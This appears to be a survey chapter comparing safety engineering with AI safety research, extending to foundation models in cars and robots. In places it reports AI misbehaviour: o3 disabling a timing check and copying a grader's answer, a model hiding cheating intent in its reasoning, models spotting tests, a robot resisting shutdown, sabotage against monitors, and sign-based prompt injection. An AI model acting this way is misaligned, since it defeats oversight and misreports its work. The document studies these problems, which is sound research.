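In 2020, Johns Hopkins University committed $30 million to an Institute for Assured Autonomy (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021). The laboratory and the university's engineering school run it jointly. The institute works on the reliability of autonomous systems, their interaction with their surroundings, and policy (*The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*).

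The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, held workshops on assured autonomy in October 2019 and February 2020, then a third event to discuss draft conclusions. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) lists 13 findings. The most important for engineers is that assurance needs "a major re-think", because autonomous systems are too complex for engineers to just adapt existing practices. An assurance argument also holds only in its intended context, so engineers have to state its assumptions and revise it as conditions change. Topcu and colleagues identify the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a serious bottleneck for verification.

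Topcu and colleagues also argue that the technical, legal and ethical problems depend on one another, and that arguably no university programme trains people to work on all of them. They found that the United States had no coordinated approach, organised community response or national research programme, and recommended a network of institutes. The workshop participants who made these judgements had an interest in more funding, but their findings suggest that the field was still scattered more than two years into DARPA's programme.

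### From superhuman AI to current machine learning

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician whose measure of evidence is used in safety cases, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the intellectual roots of AI safety to later work on this problem of control by researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. Wang and Englander note that this research started mainly in internet communities.

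Early researchers concentrated on a machine's goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even if nobody programs it to protect itself, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Developers can't solve the problem by listing everything else that matters to people, because the list would never be complete.

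AI safety entered mainstream computer science around 2015. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research activity from that year. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a research agenda in 2015 that took some of its structure from engineering. Under "verification" they asked whether developers had built the system right, and under "validity" whether they had built the right system.

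In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents that might happen with current machine learning, using a cleaning robot as the main example. Distribution shift was one of its five problems. They acknowledged that a community already worked on the safety of computer-controlled machines, and praised its formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that it had done little on modern machine learning. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme a year later.

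Some researchers stayed focused on human extinction while looking for common ground with present-day work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that many principles relevant to preventing extinction have counterparts in present-day safety and ethics, which could lead to useful collaborations.

### Two accounts of the divide

In August 2020 Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked on York's programme and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London, described the divide in a blog post for York, *A tale of two research communities*. Ward explains that "AI safety" means different things to the two groups. Assured-autonomy researchers set safety requirements for a real system and produce evidence that it meets them. The other group, which Ward calls the AI safety or "longtermist" community, studies the consequences of AI that could transform society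 or surpass human intelligence.

Ward argued that safety engineers might benefit from understanding the problems of very capable AI, and that their methods might help AI safety researchers solve some of those problems. But the two groups sometimes used the same word differently. Ward reproduced a scheme from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which "assurance" means monitoring and controlling a system in operation. To a safety engineer, assurance is justified confidence in the system, and monitoring is only one source of it.

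Aryeh Englander, who gave an earlier talk at Johns Hopkins that Ward cites, made a similar point to an AI safety audience. *Talk: Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research* (Englander, 2020) is a post about a talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In it, Englander calls assured autonomy "much larger and more established" than AI safety. Englander found that AI safety researchers usually knew the related work in machine learning, but many had not heard of assured autonomy. Until recently, neither field had done much to acknowledge the other's closely related work.

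Englander's post gives no figures for the size of either field. The claim is clearly right if assured autonomy includes all of safety engineering, which used fault trees in the 1960s. It is less certain if the field includes only work on learned components, since the three large programmes all started after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Topcu and colleagues found no organised community in the same year. The comparison may also be out of date, because governments have since set up AI safety institutes and the leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers.

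Wang and Englander then tried to cover both fields in one report for the Johns Hopkins institute. They said they knew of no other that aimed to review all of AI safety and assurance or to include every relevant discipline. Their draft overview, whose latest references date from March 2021, brings together computer scientists, safety engineers, ethics and policy researchers, and people concerned about global catastrophe. They expected very advanced AI to make nearly all the familiar problems harder and to add a few new ones, such as controlling a system that can outsmart its designers. They planned to illustrate the problems with medical software, self-driving cars and smart cities, but the outline of the remaining parts was tentative.

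### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) criticizes the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for combining four separate choices. The paper is about a similar split in research on AI ethics and society, but its argument also applies to describing assured autonomy as near-term safety and AI safety as long-term safety.

| Dimension | Usually called "near-term" | Usually called "long-term" |
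|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Especially large harms |

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a project can be near-term on one and long-term on another. For example, current algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Researchers who think only in terms of two camps may overlook such cases.

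They may also misread one another. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The two sides really disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and useful now.

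People working on assured autonomy and AI safety can differ less in whether they study current or future technology than in the harm they are trying to prevent and the evidence they can collect about it. An engineer who tries to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours is working on a current aircraft, but nobody may ever have observed that failure. An AI safety researcher may study a current chatbot because of what a later one might do.

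### Joint workshops and a shared programme

Joint meetings had begun before Ward and Englander wrote. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, helped connect the fields. According to CSER, the SafeAI workshop at a major AI conference in January 2019 included 22 papers on subjects including safety engineering and standards. CSER also sponsored a second workshop, AISafety, at another AI conference that year. A related series, WAISE, meets at SAFECOMP, a European conference on computer safety.

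The organisers also tried to draw a common map of the subject. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) summarises a February 2020 meeting whose organisers came from York, Lockheed Martin, Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Participants debated whether the map should include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The argument for including it was that some of its problems, such as giving a machine the right values, already had counterparts in current systems. The argument against was that AGI was hypothetical and some of its problems would not appear in practice until much later, so they might matter less to engineers and regulators.

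The AISafety workshop was still running in 2024, with McDermid and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute among its organisers. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that they accepted eight of 11 submissions. Konstantin Dmitriev, who had worked out how to fit a neural network into the aviation standard at level D, gave a keynote. Judging by their titles, two of the eight papers involved language models, but none dealt with controlling very capable AI. The organisers still wanted to connect short-term and long-term perspectives, but were doing so on a small scale.

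In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million in funding over two years, in partnership with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

Applicants had to define safety precisely for the whole system, list their assumptions about its environment, and support their claims with proof or experiments. These requirements would be familiar to a safety engineer. The call also covered problems closer to AI safety, such as systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, and it encouraged research into the internal logic of learned models. It excluded work on defending systems against attackers.

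The first awards went to 11 projects and totalled $10.9 million, according to NSF. They included a safety supervisor for robots at Princeton, a version of the Simplex architecture that learns from data, and a project on power grids. Only two of the 11 project summaries are mainly about generative AI, and one of those two projects, at Harvard, has "Near and Long Term" in its title. A funder worried about advanced AI therefore helped pay for a good deal of assured autonomy research. The call has since closed.

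Individual engineers have also contributed to work on the most capable models. McDermid reviewed the British government's paper *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, cites a paper written for a 2024 conference of the UK's AI Safety Institute about lessons from critical-systems engineering.

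### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research on general-purpose AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of the meeting, organises the development of AI around "the classic safety engineering framework" of specification, validation, design and verification. It defines verification and validation with almost the same two questions as the 2015 agenda, and Russell and Tegmark were on the planning committee. Its section on system safety recommends studying whole organisations as well as models, and cites aircraft and nuclear reactors as precedents.

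The engineers themselves were harder to find among the contributors, who came mainly from universities, AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. None of the listed contributors came from York's centre, Johns Hopkins, or a car or aircraft manufacturer. The planning committee drew on 13 named research frameworks, none of them from York, DARPA's programme or the Computing Community Consortium.

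A second meeting in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The document keeps the engineering framework but excludes "narrow systems such as self-driving cars". It adds a companion report on AI agents, which names runtime assurance as one of ten principles. The consensus therefore excludes many of the machines for which engineers in assured autonomy had developed runtime assurance.

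They also report that some frontier models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which participants in the 2020 workshop might have considered hypothetical. The writers call capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control a major challenge for safety testing in practice. The argument for leaving such problems to the future is therefore weaker than it was in 2020. The writers add that audits of system and organisational safety remain uncommon in AI.

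### Evidence from citations and co-authorship

There seems to be no published count of how often researchers in assured autonomy and AI safety cite each other. The closest large study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), examined the split between AI safety and AI ethics. It analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. The result shows how separate two neighbouring communities can remain, but the study measured co-authorship at conferences where safety engineers don't usually publish.

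The 2025 edition of the Singapore document cites two papers in its passage on safety cases, both from AI safety. The 2026 edition cites four, including one by Ibrahim Habli, a co-author of AMLAS, and colleagues. One paper from the assurance side is weak evidence of a trend, though it is in the direction Ward and Englander hoped for.

Researchers disagree about how far the fields should merge. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, finds that AI safety research already covers a broad range of concerns and calls for closer ties to traditional safety engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues from a system-safety perspective that mainstream discussion still treats safety too much as a technical property of models. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that defining the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude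 some projects that aim to prevent harm from AI.

The idea of a safety case comes from safety-critical industries, but according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the safety cases now proposed for frontier AI depart significantly from many of the methods those industries base theirs on.

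## Which technical problems do the two fields share, and where do they part?

AI safety researchers and safety engineers work on many of the same problems under different names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five and groups them by where a design goes wrong. Designers may give a system the wrong objective. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check the system against it often. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still behave badly because of how it learns.

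In 2018, researchers at DeepMind sorted a longer list of safety problems into three groups. Specification concerns what the system should do, and robustness concerns how it copes with disturbances. Assurance in this grouping means monitoring and control, as Ward noted.

| AI safety problem | Example with a cleaning robot | DeepMind's group | Safety-engineering counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Specification | Hazards missing from the requirements |
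| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | Specification | Requirements that an unsafe design can meet |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask people about everything it might throw away | Specification (closest fit) | Human supervision |
| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Robustness | Operating limits and runtime assurance |
| Distribution shift | Uses harsh factory chemicals in an office | Robustness | Operational design domain |
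| Interpretability | – | Assurance | Design review and traceability |
| Interruptibility | – | Assurance | Emergency stop and fallback |

The matches are approximate. Interpretability and interruptibility (whether people can stop the system) come from DeepMind's list, so they have no cleaning-robot example.

### Objectives and requirements

Suppose that a car's planner always chooses the action with the lower expected penalty. Its designers have set the penalty at 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each second of delay. The car detects what might be a pedestrian, and waiting one second would remove the risk. If the planner estimates the probability of a collision at 0.0005, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, while waiting has a penalty of 1, so the car drives on. The planner has worked as designed, but over 2,000 such encounters the car would hit about one person.

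With these penalties, the car waits only if the risk is above one in 1,000. The designers could raise the penalty for a collision to ten million, which would lower the threshold to one in ten million. But if pulling away always carries a higher risk than that, the car would never move. A safety engineer would more likely write a separate constraint, such as "do not proceed while a person may be in the car's path", and let the planner save time only within that constraint. Somebody then has to define "may be in the car's path", which brings back the problem of the missing specification. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) objects that a single objective function covers many dangerous situations without anyone having to state them.

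Hand-written software can contain the same mistake. Uber's engineers made a similar trade when they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. Machine learning adds a powerful search for solutions. Wang and Englander warn that if what people specify differs at all from what they want, an optimiser is liable to find a new and possibly dangerous solution that meets the specification but isn't what they wanted.

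Suppose the planner is considering 100 possible manoeuvres, each with a true collision risk of 0.002, and waiting is better than any of them. Its risk estimates vary, and one comes out at 0.0005. The planner picks that manoeuvre instead of waiting because the estimate is too low. Amodei and colleagues relate such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain.

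A poor proxy can do harm without any deliberate gaming. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that US healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. The model used patients' healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy had introduced it.

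In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported clear cases of gaming in its tests of o3, an OpenAI model. In one test, o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled a step needed to time the program properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" each time. The model could identify what the user wanted, but its training had not made it reliably act on that, so a clearer statement of the task might not have helped much.

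One way to detect gaming is to keep a second measure that the system can't see. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents simple simulated worlds in which a learning program receives a reward while a hidden function scores how safely it behaves. A high reward with a low hidden score indicates a badly specified objective. For a similar reason, safety engineers have people who did not develop a system verify it. Both methods work only if the second check captures something the first one missed.

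The fields differ more over side effects. An engineer lists the hazards of a particular machine, whereas Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty that would discourage harm nobody had listed. Penalising every change from the starting state would give a robot a reason to stop people from moving things. It is better to penalise differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues did not expect a general method to replace testing or a study of how each system might fail.

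### Exploration and operating limits

In reinforcement learning, a system has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. A poor choice may crash a helicopter, whereas in a video game it only loses a few points. Developers can do much of the exploration in simulation, and aviation's draft standard avoids the problem for now by excluding reinforcement learning.

The two fields have very similar solutions to the problem of safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting a system explore freely inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable, or allowing an action only if a trusted controller could recover from the result. Under the second rule, an aircraft may dive as long as it can pull out in time. A Simplex monitor applies the same test, and Auto GCAS applies a version of it on F-16s.

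This works if engineers can describe the safe region. They can for an aircraft's altitude, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a system running a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to program a response to each. AI agents that work with software pose a similar problem. Engineers can give an agent read-only access to some files, back up others and cap its spending. But even an agent that can only send emails could send a confidential document to the wrong person, and no fallback can recover it.

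### Oversight by people

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that developers who partly automated tasks such as driving and diagnosis have often relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. Safety engineers ask whether the human supervisor will notice a problem and respond in time. Dobbe applies a lesson from the system-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, that operator error is a product of the operator's working environment.

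One of Dobbe's examples is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB found that the car's design had let the driver disengage for long periods, but telling drivers to pay attention would not change that design.

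Scalable oversight addresses the shortage of human time to check a system's work. If people checked a million answers during training and spent five minutes on each, this would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Amodei and colleagues propose carefully evaluating the system on only a small fraction of tasks and having it learn which easier-to-check signals predict the result. A cleaning robot might learn that visible dirt is usually a good guide to whether a room is clean. Occasional thorough checks remain necessary, because the robot could also hide dirt under a rug.

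Extra time does not help a person who can't judge the answer, as may happen with a long computer program or a specialised scientific argument. A supervisor in a test car can at least see the pedestrian. AI safety researchers have proposed using other models to find errors and explain them to the human judge. But models that learned from similar data may overlook the same errors, just as two pedestrian detectors may miss the same pedestrian.

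### Interpretability as evidence

Reviewers of hand-written software can trace each part of the code to a requirement. Interpretability researchers try to make neural networks similarly traceable by working out what their internal parts compute. They might find a group of neurons that responds to pedestrians, which would help explain how a detector works. But a reviewer would also need to know that nothing elsewhere in the network can override those neurons, which requires understanding much more of it. Wang and Englander add that even specifying what kind or degree of interpretability an application needs is hard.

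I. J. Good's measure of evidence compares how likely a result is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose researchers build a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags deception. It leaves 99% of honest answers and 50% of deceptive ones unflagged. The lack of a flag then multiplies the odds that an answer is honest by 0.99/0.5, or about two, which is helpful but far from the confidence that a safety-critical use would require. The 50% may also come from deception that the researchers staged. If the probe misses 99% of deception in real use, the lack of a flag is no evidence of honesty.

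Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is easier to review than their neurons. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that read the first model's reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore be very cautious about training it to make that reasoning look good.

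### Where frontier AI differs

Much of safety engineering depends on a stated operating domain. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the traditional process into eight steps, starting with a description of the environment and ending with an assurance case. It reports that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from failed verification. Investigators have instead traced the failures to the validation of requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not properly address the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

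Learned components make specification and verification harder. For a general-purpose model, the earlier steps are difficult too, because the developer does not know where customers will use it. This adds uncertainty at the stage that already causes trouble in aviation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks properly without a defined operating envelope. The paper proposes defining an operational design domain for each application.

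The harms that most concern AI safety researchers may also have no precedent. Aviation regulators could derive the target of one in a billion from accident records, but no such record exists for AI systems that escape human control. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Even that calculation assumes that the systems and their uses stay the same, when each new generation of models is a different system.

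Engineers sometimes deal with rare events by designing for the worst credible one, such as the largest tsunami that might hit a nuclear plant. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar approach for AI but acknowledge that listing enough events may be difficult. They also warn against studying only catastrophes, because a minor harm may become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes acceptable risk as a matter for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide together.

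A third difficulty is that a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the model sometimes showed awareness that it was being evaluated. This makes good test results weaker evidence, though it does not prove that a model behaves worse in ordinary use. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal any misbehaviour.

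The car industry offers a partial precedent for AI models that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and control pollution fully only during them. Outside researchers had helped uncover this by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. Monitoring a model in real use can also reveal that it behaves differently than it did in tests, but only after people have begun to rely on it, which may be too late if the first failure is severe.

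Amodei and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2016. They suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that developers plant in a system's surroundings so they can stop the system if it exploits one. They noted that a sufficiently capable system might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways.

### How far security engineering helps

Security engineers assume that an intelligent attacker is looking for weaknesses, so they don't multiply the failure rates of two locks if one burglar can pick both. Such an attacker is a better model of reward hacking than random failure is. Security practices such as isolating a system, giving it as few permissions as possible and keeping logs out of its reach also apply directly to AI agents.

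Security engineering usually protects a system from its surroundings, while safety, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, protects the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf makes the same distinction and concludes that threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how, is less suitable for finding the harms a model itself might cause. The method fits better if analysts draw the boundary around the company's computers and treat the model as a possible attacker inside it, like an employee who may misuse legitimate access.

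A research area called AI control takes this approach. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways of having a strong, untrusted model write programs, which were then checked for sabotage using a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human review. The arrangement resembles Simplex, but with an adversary as the primary controller. A "red team" of people acted on the strong model's behalf and tried to get sabotage past the checks, so the result did not depend on the model revealing its intentions in a test.

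It depended on the red team being at least as good at sabotage as the model. Security engineers also have to judge how capable an attacker could be when they decide which attackers to defend against, and they have little evidence for judging a future model. Security methods also don't define what counts as harm. An agent that stays within its permissions may still cause harm by carrying out a badly specified task, so developers also need hazard analysis.

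### The system-safety criticism

Leveson and researchers influenced by her work argue that safety is a property of a whole system and its use, not of any single component. Dobbe criticises *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for concentrating on the objective, the model and the data. Even if developers remove a statistical bias from a model that predicts crime, police who use it may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests may become the data for the next model.

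Reliability can also be a misleading goal. In a later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe describes a very accurate facial recognition system that helps someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, since nobody can state a model's safety requirements without knowing its context.

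Khlaaf objects to equating alignment with safety. In Khlaaf's view, making a system do what people want is a requirement like any other, whereas safety analysis identifies harm that could follow even if the system meets its requirements. Developers who treat the two as the same, Khlaaf argues, can avoid doing the safety analysis. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further and accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established methods with vague ones that make military AI easier to adopt.

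Parts of traditional safety engineering are open to the same criticism. Khlaaf considers fault trees unsuitable for AI because they were developed for parts that fail at random, while software fails because of its design. Leveson writes that probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. Kroll and colleagues recall that when Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, it cited a flight-control subsystem's good record on a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Similarly, a neural network's verification for one vehicle might not hold in another.

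A model's good benchmark score can't show that a hospital or car using it is safe, but some dangerous capabilities are present in the model itself. A thrust reverser can make an aircraft crash only if it is installed in one, whereas a model that can help design a biological weapon keeps that ability wherever someone runs it. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the developer's filters, monitors and rules for users no longer apply. Harm still depends on access to laboratories and materials, so testing the model does not replace analysing the system, but it can identify a hazard that will be present in every system built on that model.

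Changing the model can also be good system safety. Kroll and colleagues say it is better to design a hazard out than to control it afterwards, and a developer who leaves a dangerous capability out of a model has designed out a hazard. They still reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, particularly from hypothetical future systems, because they think such questions distract from how real systems cause harm.

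Others apply Leveson's methods to those questions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats loss of control over AI as a system leaving its safety constraints, and uses STPA to trace how that might happen. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that these methods will prevent bad outcomes much more effectively than current ones. That prediction is untested, but analysts who disagree about how likely loss of control is can still use the methods to ask which commands, feedback and assumptions would have to fail before it happened.

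## What changes when the component is a large general-purpose model?

Developers trained SMIRK's pedestrian detector and the ACAS Xu networks for one job each. Foundation models, such as language models, are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Vision-language models also accept images, and vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats Google's 2023 model RT-2 as the turning point. RT-2 encoded a robot's movements as tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, so it could output movements the same way it output words. Many newer models pass the language model's internal state to a second network, the action head, which produces the movement.

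### Four roles

Waymo uses a foundation model for perception. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that helps its cars interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lanes are clear. A faster network combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control.

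A model can also act as a planner. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in June 2026, has 32 billion parameters and chooses manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lanes. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, it can pass its proposed path and its reasoning to further planning software, which may reject them.

In an end-to-end policy, one network takes in camera images and outputs the controls. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that such a network drives the company's cars, and in early 2026 that its robotaxis were running in Austin without a safety driver. Robots are less advanced. *MemVLN* (2026) tested a model that follows written instructions to steer a humanoid robot, and the best version succeeded in 14 of 30 runs in a single room.

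Engineers also use foundation models as tools. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that produces simulated camera and lidar data for testing its cars. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts code for the controllers that run factory machines, and an engineer checks the code before using it.

Clinics mostly use these models as advisers. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues studied a language model that reviewed clinicians' decisions at 15 clinics in Nairobi and warned of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Developers can also avoid using a learned model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital triage that applies rules written by clinicians, so staff can examine how it reached a suggestion.

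Only the end-to-end policy has direct control. In the other roles, software or a person can stop the model's mistakes, but a clinician who accepts every suggestion gives the model control in practice. An engineer's tool can also cause harm indirectly, for example if a simulator never produces a hazard that the car later meets on the road. Waymo derives its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that grades the driving from the same foundation model, so all three might share a blind spot.

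### New problems for assurance

A conventional route planner sends a car a few fixed commands, such as "left" or "straight on", and testers can try each one in every scenario. They can't do this for a model that takes instructions in ordinary language, because a vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word instructions. Most are nonsense, but many of the rest are different wordings of the same request, and some would be dangerous to follow. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tested driving models with instructions that conflicted with the scene, and all the existing models did much worse. Its own model first predicts how far to comply with an instruction. This reduced collisions under unsafe instructions to 38, from 60 for the best version of an earlier model.

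Instructions can also come from the surroundings. *CHAI* (2025) found that text on signs could redirect models controlling drones and cars, with success rates of up to 93%. A car cannot ignore all signs, because it has to obey some of them, such as one held up by a road worker.

The output may have no fixed form either. A detector returns boxes in agreed units, whereas a language model might answer "possible obstruction, proceed with care". Somebody has to write software that turns this answer into a speed, and that software may produce a different speed if the wording changes slightly.

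An integrator, a company that builds someone else's model into its product, also knows less about that model than its developer does. SMIRK's developers could discover that their training images contained no construction workers. A carmaker usually can't check a supplier's model this way, because even suppliers that publish a model's weights rarely publish all of its training data. Nvidia expects carmakers to distil Alpamayo 2 Super by training a smaller model to imitate it, so the model in the car will differ from the one Nvidia tested. Outside suppliers already operate at scale, and the press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) says the company has delivered driving systems in over 250,000 production vehicles.

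Suppliers also update their models. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, its behaviour may change without the integrator doing anything. An integrator that holds a copy can choose when to update, but it still has to find out what else the update changed.

### Experiments on driving and robots

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six driving models react to something in their path. The study inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 recorded scenes, placing it where the vehicle would be in 0.5 to 2 seconds. Each edited scene differed from the original only in the object and its shadow, so any change in a model's planned path was a response to the object.

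A car travelling at 40 km/h is about 22 m from an object it will reach in two seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 8 m to stop, plus 6 m if it takes half a second to react. The table shows how much seeing the object increased the share of safe plans when the car was two seconds away.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 points | 35.7 | 25.7 |
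| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The Alpamayo figures come from a different set of scenes, closer to those models' training data. Even in the best result, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of plans ended in a collision, compared with about 98% if the model had ignored the pedestrian.

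The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. When a pedestrian appeared, the text nearly always changed to an instruction to slow down or stop for that pedestrian, but in most cases the planned path did not slow enough. Even when the researchers supplied an instruction to stop immediately, both models collided in most scenes. Reading a language model's reasoning helped OpenAI's researchers catch cheating, but a reviewer who read only the Alpamayo models' reasoning would wrongly expect the car to stop.

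The experiment also shows how an update could make a model less safe. ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each of three training stages. From one version to the next, the score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. At speeds below 20 km/h, the benefit of seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first drop may partly reflect a change of action head. Still, a carmaker that looked only at the ordinary score would have chosen the version that reacted least to the stationary car.

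Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained only ReCogDrive's action head, on edited scenes paired with suitable braking paths. They also included scenes with the object out of the way, so that the model would not learn to brake for every edited image. Averaged over all objects and warning times, the benefit of seeing the object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the ordinary driving score fell by only 0.2. In real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. Probably the language part of the model had already recognised the hazards, and the action head had been trained on too few examples of hard braking.

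These figures are not crash rates, because each model made only one four-second plan from a recording. A real car replans several times a second and might brake later. Some of the tests with half a second's warning were also impossible to pass by braking.

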